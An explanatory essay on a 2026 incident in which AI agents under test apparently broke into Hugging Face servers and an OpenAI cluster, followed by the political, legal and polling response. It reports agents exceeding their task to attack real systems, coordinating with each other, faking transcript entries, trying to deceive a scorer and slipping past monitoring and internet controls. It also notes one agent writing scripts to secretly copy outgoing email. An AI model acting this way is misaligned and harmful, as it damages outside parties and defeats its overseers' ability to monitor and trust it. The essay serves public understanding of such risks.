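On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords on the public internet. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's technical report says they eventually ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They lost access on 13 July. Between then and 19 July, other agents took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

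OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion. Before July, OpenAI had software monitoring many of its training runs, but not these tests. It says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved that system using what it learned from the investigation, so the earlier software might not have done as well.

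### A very detailed record

The written record of the attack is far more detailed than the photographs from Halabja. METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and their "chains of thought", the text a model produces while working through a problem. In the transcripts, some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. One agent paused because it was about to harm a real company's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part.

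OpenAI admitted it was responsible, so people did not have to guess as they did at Halabja. But it also controlled the evidence. It chose the dates METR could examine, could remove any non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR says that its team took no payment and that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong calls the terms extremely restrictive and asks for the access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

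The agents had damaged the record too. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to find. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found them unreliable and could not rule out that they had misled it.

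There is strong evidence for the main events but weaker evidence about the agents' motives. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, gave the mild interpretation that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is compatible with METR's findings, since an agent can do serious damage while trying only to pass a test.

### The response

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". For two weeks it suspended part of the training of models it planned to release, and on 26 August it said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run two days later. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, after another agent got around its internet controls. These pauses cost OpenAI money and delayed its work, which makes them more convincing than a statement of concern, though the company itself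 decided when to resume.

Hawley opened an inquiry with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other senators made separate demands of the company (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI, at which Altman declined to testify (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Hawley wanted companies to be liable for what their agents do, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. The day before the hearing, a legal campaign group had sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

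Also on 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump called it an agreement to "self-police". He has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, although Altman, Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had all called for a coordinated slowdown.

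In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that four popular chatbots had given its testers information useful for planning terrorist attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the tests, wants hearings in the new Congress (Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older model. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). The same day, a Democratic and a Republican senator warned the head of the White House's AI task force that American defences were falling behind.

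The US senators' letter warning the White House about AI-enabled cyber threats followed a week of computer failures that had halted American air travel and interrupted some banking services. Their examples of AI-related threats included rogue AI disrupting banking services. The homeland security chief had said the day before that the failures came from ageing systems and not from cyberattacks, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Most people cannot tell an AI attack from an ordinary breakdown by looking at a blank screen, while gas and burns are much easier to recognise.

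### Researchers and departing employees

When an incident injures nobody, the people best placed to describe the danger are those who build or test the systems. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had got wrong before she saw the transcripts. She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted answers, but found hundreds working together and trying to deceive the scorer. She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

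Other people with access to the transcripts could check these observations. Cotra also thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and that agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. Her access makes these forecasts worth hearing, but neither she nor her readers have seen a takeover. She worries that later agents will hide their actions better, so this may be the last clear warning. Some readers were less impressed. One asked why OpenAI had not simply unplugged the internet, and another thought the agents were just trying very hard to finish a task.

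Employees who resign are less free to show their evidence. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10 per cent within ten years, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

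Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising, since a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. It is fair to ask this of an executive, but advertising is a poor explanation when someone gives up money to leave. NDTV reported that Coxon left before he was entitled to his shares in the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI and expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. These sacrifices are good evidence that people believe what they say, but they do not show that a 10 per cent estimate is correct. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

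Insiders are most useful when they testify about things they have seen, such as an alert that staff ignored or a test the company skipped. Hubinger's estimate is more like the Franck Report's forecast that the bomb would immediately horrify people. That forecast was wrong, even though the scientists who made it knew the weapon well.

### What the public thinks

Polls show no clear rise in alarm about AI after the July incident, so the reports on it do not seem to have worked as the photographs in *Life* were meant to. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63 per cent in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 71 per cent in a YouGov poll for the *Economist* in May. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll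 finds* (2026) reports 64 per cent in an Associated Press-NORC poll in October, after the attack and months of news about it. The three pollsters used different wording and methods, so comparing their results could miss a modest change but should show a large one.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked the same question in August and September, and the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent. With 1,277 respondents, a three-point change could easily be chance. The August poll was also taken after OpenAI had disclosed the attack, so it does not measure opinion before the disclosure.

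Most Americans were already worried. In the September poll, 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good, 13 per cent thought it would be bad, and 73 per cent thought developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control was a very or extremely important task for the government. One of them, a Minnesota truck driver, mentioned *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", but he was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks.

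Few people act on the fear of extinction from AI. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the sample expected extinction but did not rank AI that highly, which means that only about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction did, hardly more than voters in general. The survey took place before the July attack. People may doubt that voting can do anything about extinction, or may tell a pollster it is likely without quite believing it.

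### Does sympathy carry over to catastrophe?

Some campaigners hope that people moved by a child's death will also come to fear worse things from AI. Hawley's record offers some support for this. He held the hearing with the parents in 2025 and the one on rogue agents a year later, and both times he wanted companies to pay for damage. But he is only one senator, and he had been a critic of large technology companies for years.

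YouGov found that 79 per cent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on children's development, but 41 per cent were concerned about technology ending the human race. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that warnings of catastrophe do not reduce concern about immediate harms. No published experiment appears to have tested whether hearing a bereaved parent makes people more worried about catastrophe.

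Distrust of the companies may carry over more easily than sympathy does. Garcia accused Character.AI of putting a race for profit ahead of safety, and critics of the largest AI companies make the same accusation about catastrophic risk. Someone who believes her has reason to doubt a company's promise that its agents are under control, whether or not they think about her son. In *Questions for the Record* (Raine, 2025), Adam's father told senators that "transparency and accountability must be the rule", which would also apply to a company that missed warnings about its agents.

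Reports on incidents such as the July attack have mainly affected people with some power over AI. They gave senators specific failures to ask about, and OpenAI changed how it monitors its tests. Truman also held back because of reports the public had not seen. But photographs such as those from Halabja show people who were harmed, while the transcripts show a company losing control of its software. A reader can believe everything in the transcripts and still think the remedy is better computer security.

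### Visible harm and the worst harm

Governments have so far restricted AI most firmly where they can see victims. Sexual deepfakes led to criminal penalties and a ban, and the deaths of teenagers led to chatbot rules that include a right to sue. The attack that came nearest to a loss of control led to inquiries and a voluntary accord. If this pattern continues, campaigns built on testimony could leave the largest danger almost unregulated, much as the nuclear test ban removed fallout from children's milk while the arsenals grew.

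The best counterexample is SB 53, a California law on catastrophic risk that no victim had prompted. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, two weeks before he signed SB 243. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish how they assess such risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Legislators acted on researchers' arguments, as diplomats did when they banned blinding lasers.

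But SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, and it does not ban any system, however dangerous. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill a year earlier. Even the duty to report depends partly on visible harm, because losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers, but an escape like the one in July is not reportable simply because the company lost control.
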